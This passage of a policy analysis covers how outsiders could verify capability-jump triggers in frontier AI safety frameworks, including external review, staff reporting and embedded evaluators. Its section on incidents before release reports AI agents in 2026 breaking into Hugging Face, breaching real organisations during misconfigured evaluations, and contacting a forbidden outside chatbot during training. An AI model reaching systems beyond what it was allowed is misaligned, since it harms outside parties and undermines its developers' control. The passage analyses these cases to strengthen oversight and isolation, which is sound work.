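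### What an outsider would need

To check a trigger, an outsider needs the name of the reference model and the date of its evaluation, the metric, and the measured multiple with its margin of error. The outsider also needs the dates on which the new model crossed the threshold and the tests began and ended, to tell whether the developer ran the tests during training or after deciding on a release. If the reference model is secret, a developer can compare each new model with a recent, untested one, so that the multiple always looks small. If the metric is secret, the developer can switch from effective compute to raw compute when that gives a lower figure.

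Anthropic has come closest to publishing all of this. For Opus 4.1, it named the reference model and the metric and concluded that the rise was below fourfold, but it did not publish the multiple itself. NAVER specified neither a reference model nor a definite metric for its sixfold rule. Google and OpenAI no longer have a multiple to report.

Publishing the multiple would not necessarily reveal a model's size or cost. A competitor who knew the reference model's compute could learn something about its successor, but a rounded range, such as four to six times, would reveal little.

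Outside review is currently mostly optional. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must commission a review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. GovAI describes the capability condition as a very high bar, and an ordinary sixfold rise may fall well short of it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. When the full process applies, at least one reviewer receives each section of the report, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

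Employees may be better placed to notice a missed test. Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 of them, lets staff report suspected violations anonymously, and updates the board on those reports every quarter. This process can catch a missed test only if the staff who can see the measurements also know what the rule required.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could provide a stronger check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies admit outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment.

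Evaluators embedded in a company could in principle examine training logs, checkpoint dates, the loss measurements behind an effective-compute figure, and test results for unannounced models. METR has already had some of this access, since Anthropic shared capability scores for unreleased models with it and OpenAI let it read a model's raw reasoning. To verify a trigger, embedded evaluators would need such access throughout training, not just in the weeks before a release. They would also need permission to say publicly that a model had crossed the threshold and that no test had followed. If a confidentiality agreement prevented this, they could still press the company to keep its promise, but the public would have to rely on the company's own account of whether it had.

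### Incidents before release

In several incidents in 2026, models reached outside systems during testing or training. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot that it was not supposed to reach, and OpenAI stopped the run, the Press Trust of India reported.

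Testing a model only before release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm. During reinforcement learning, a model may act on its own with software tools many times before anyone considers launching it. Under version 3.1, Google requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, so all of training could pass without one. A capability-jump trigger that applies during training would partly close that gap.

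However, two of these three cases happened during evaluations, so more evaluations would not have been enough. Testing a model's hacking ability is hazardous if the model can reach real systems. When a sixfold trigger fires, the model may be far more capable than any the evaluators have tested, so they should isolate it according to what it might be able to do rather than what its predecessor could do. They can start with tests that need no tools or network access, and have an independent reviewer check the isolation before they move on to agent tasks.

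On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case for frontier reinforcement-learning runs to continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Training would stop unless the developer could justify continuing, whereas under a capability-jump trigger it usually continues unless a test gives a bad result.

The justification can also go out of date during the run, for instance if it depends on the model failing nearly all of a set of realistic hacking tasks and a later checkpoint completes many of them. A trigger based on test results could determine when the developer has to pause training and write a new safety case before resuming.

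In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, so a two-week pause could be long enough for a quick capability check, but probably not for a full assessment, for which Anthropic allowed a month.
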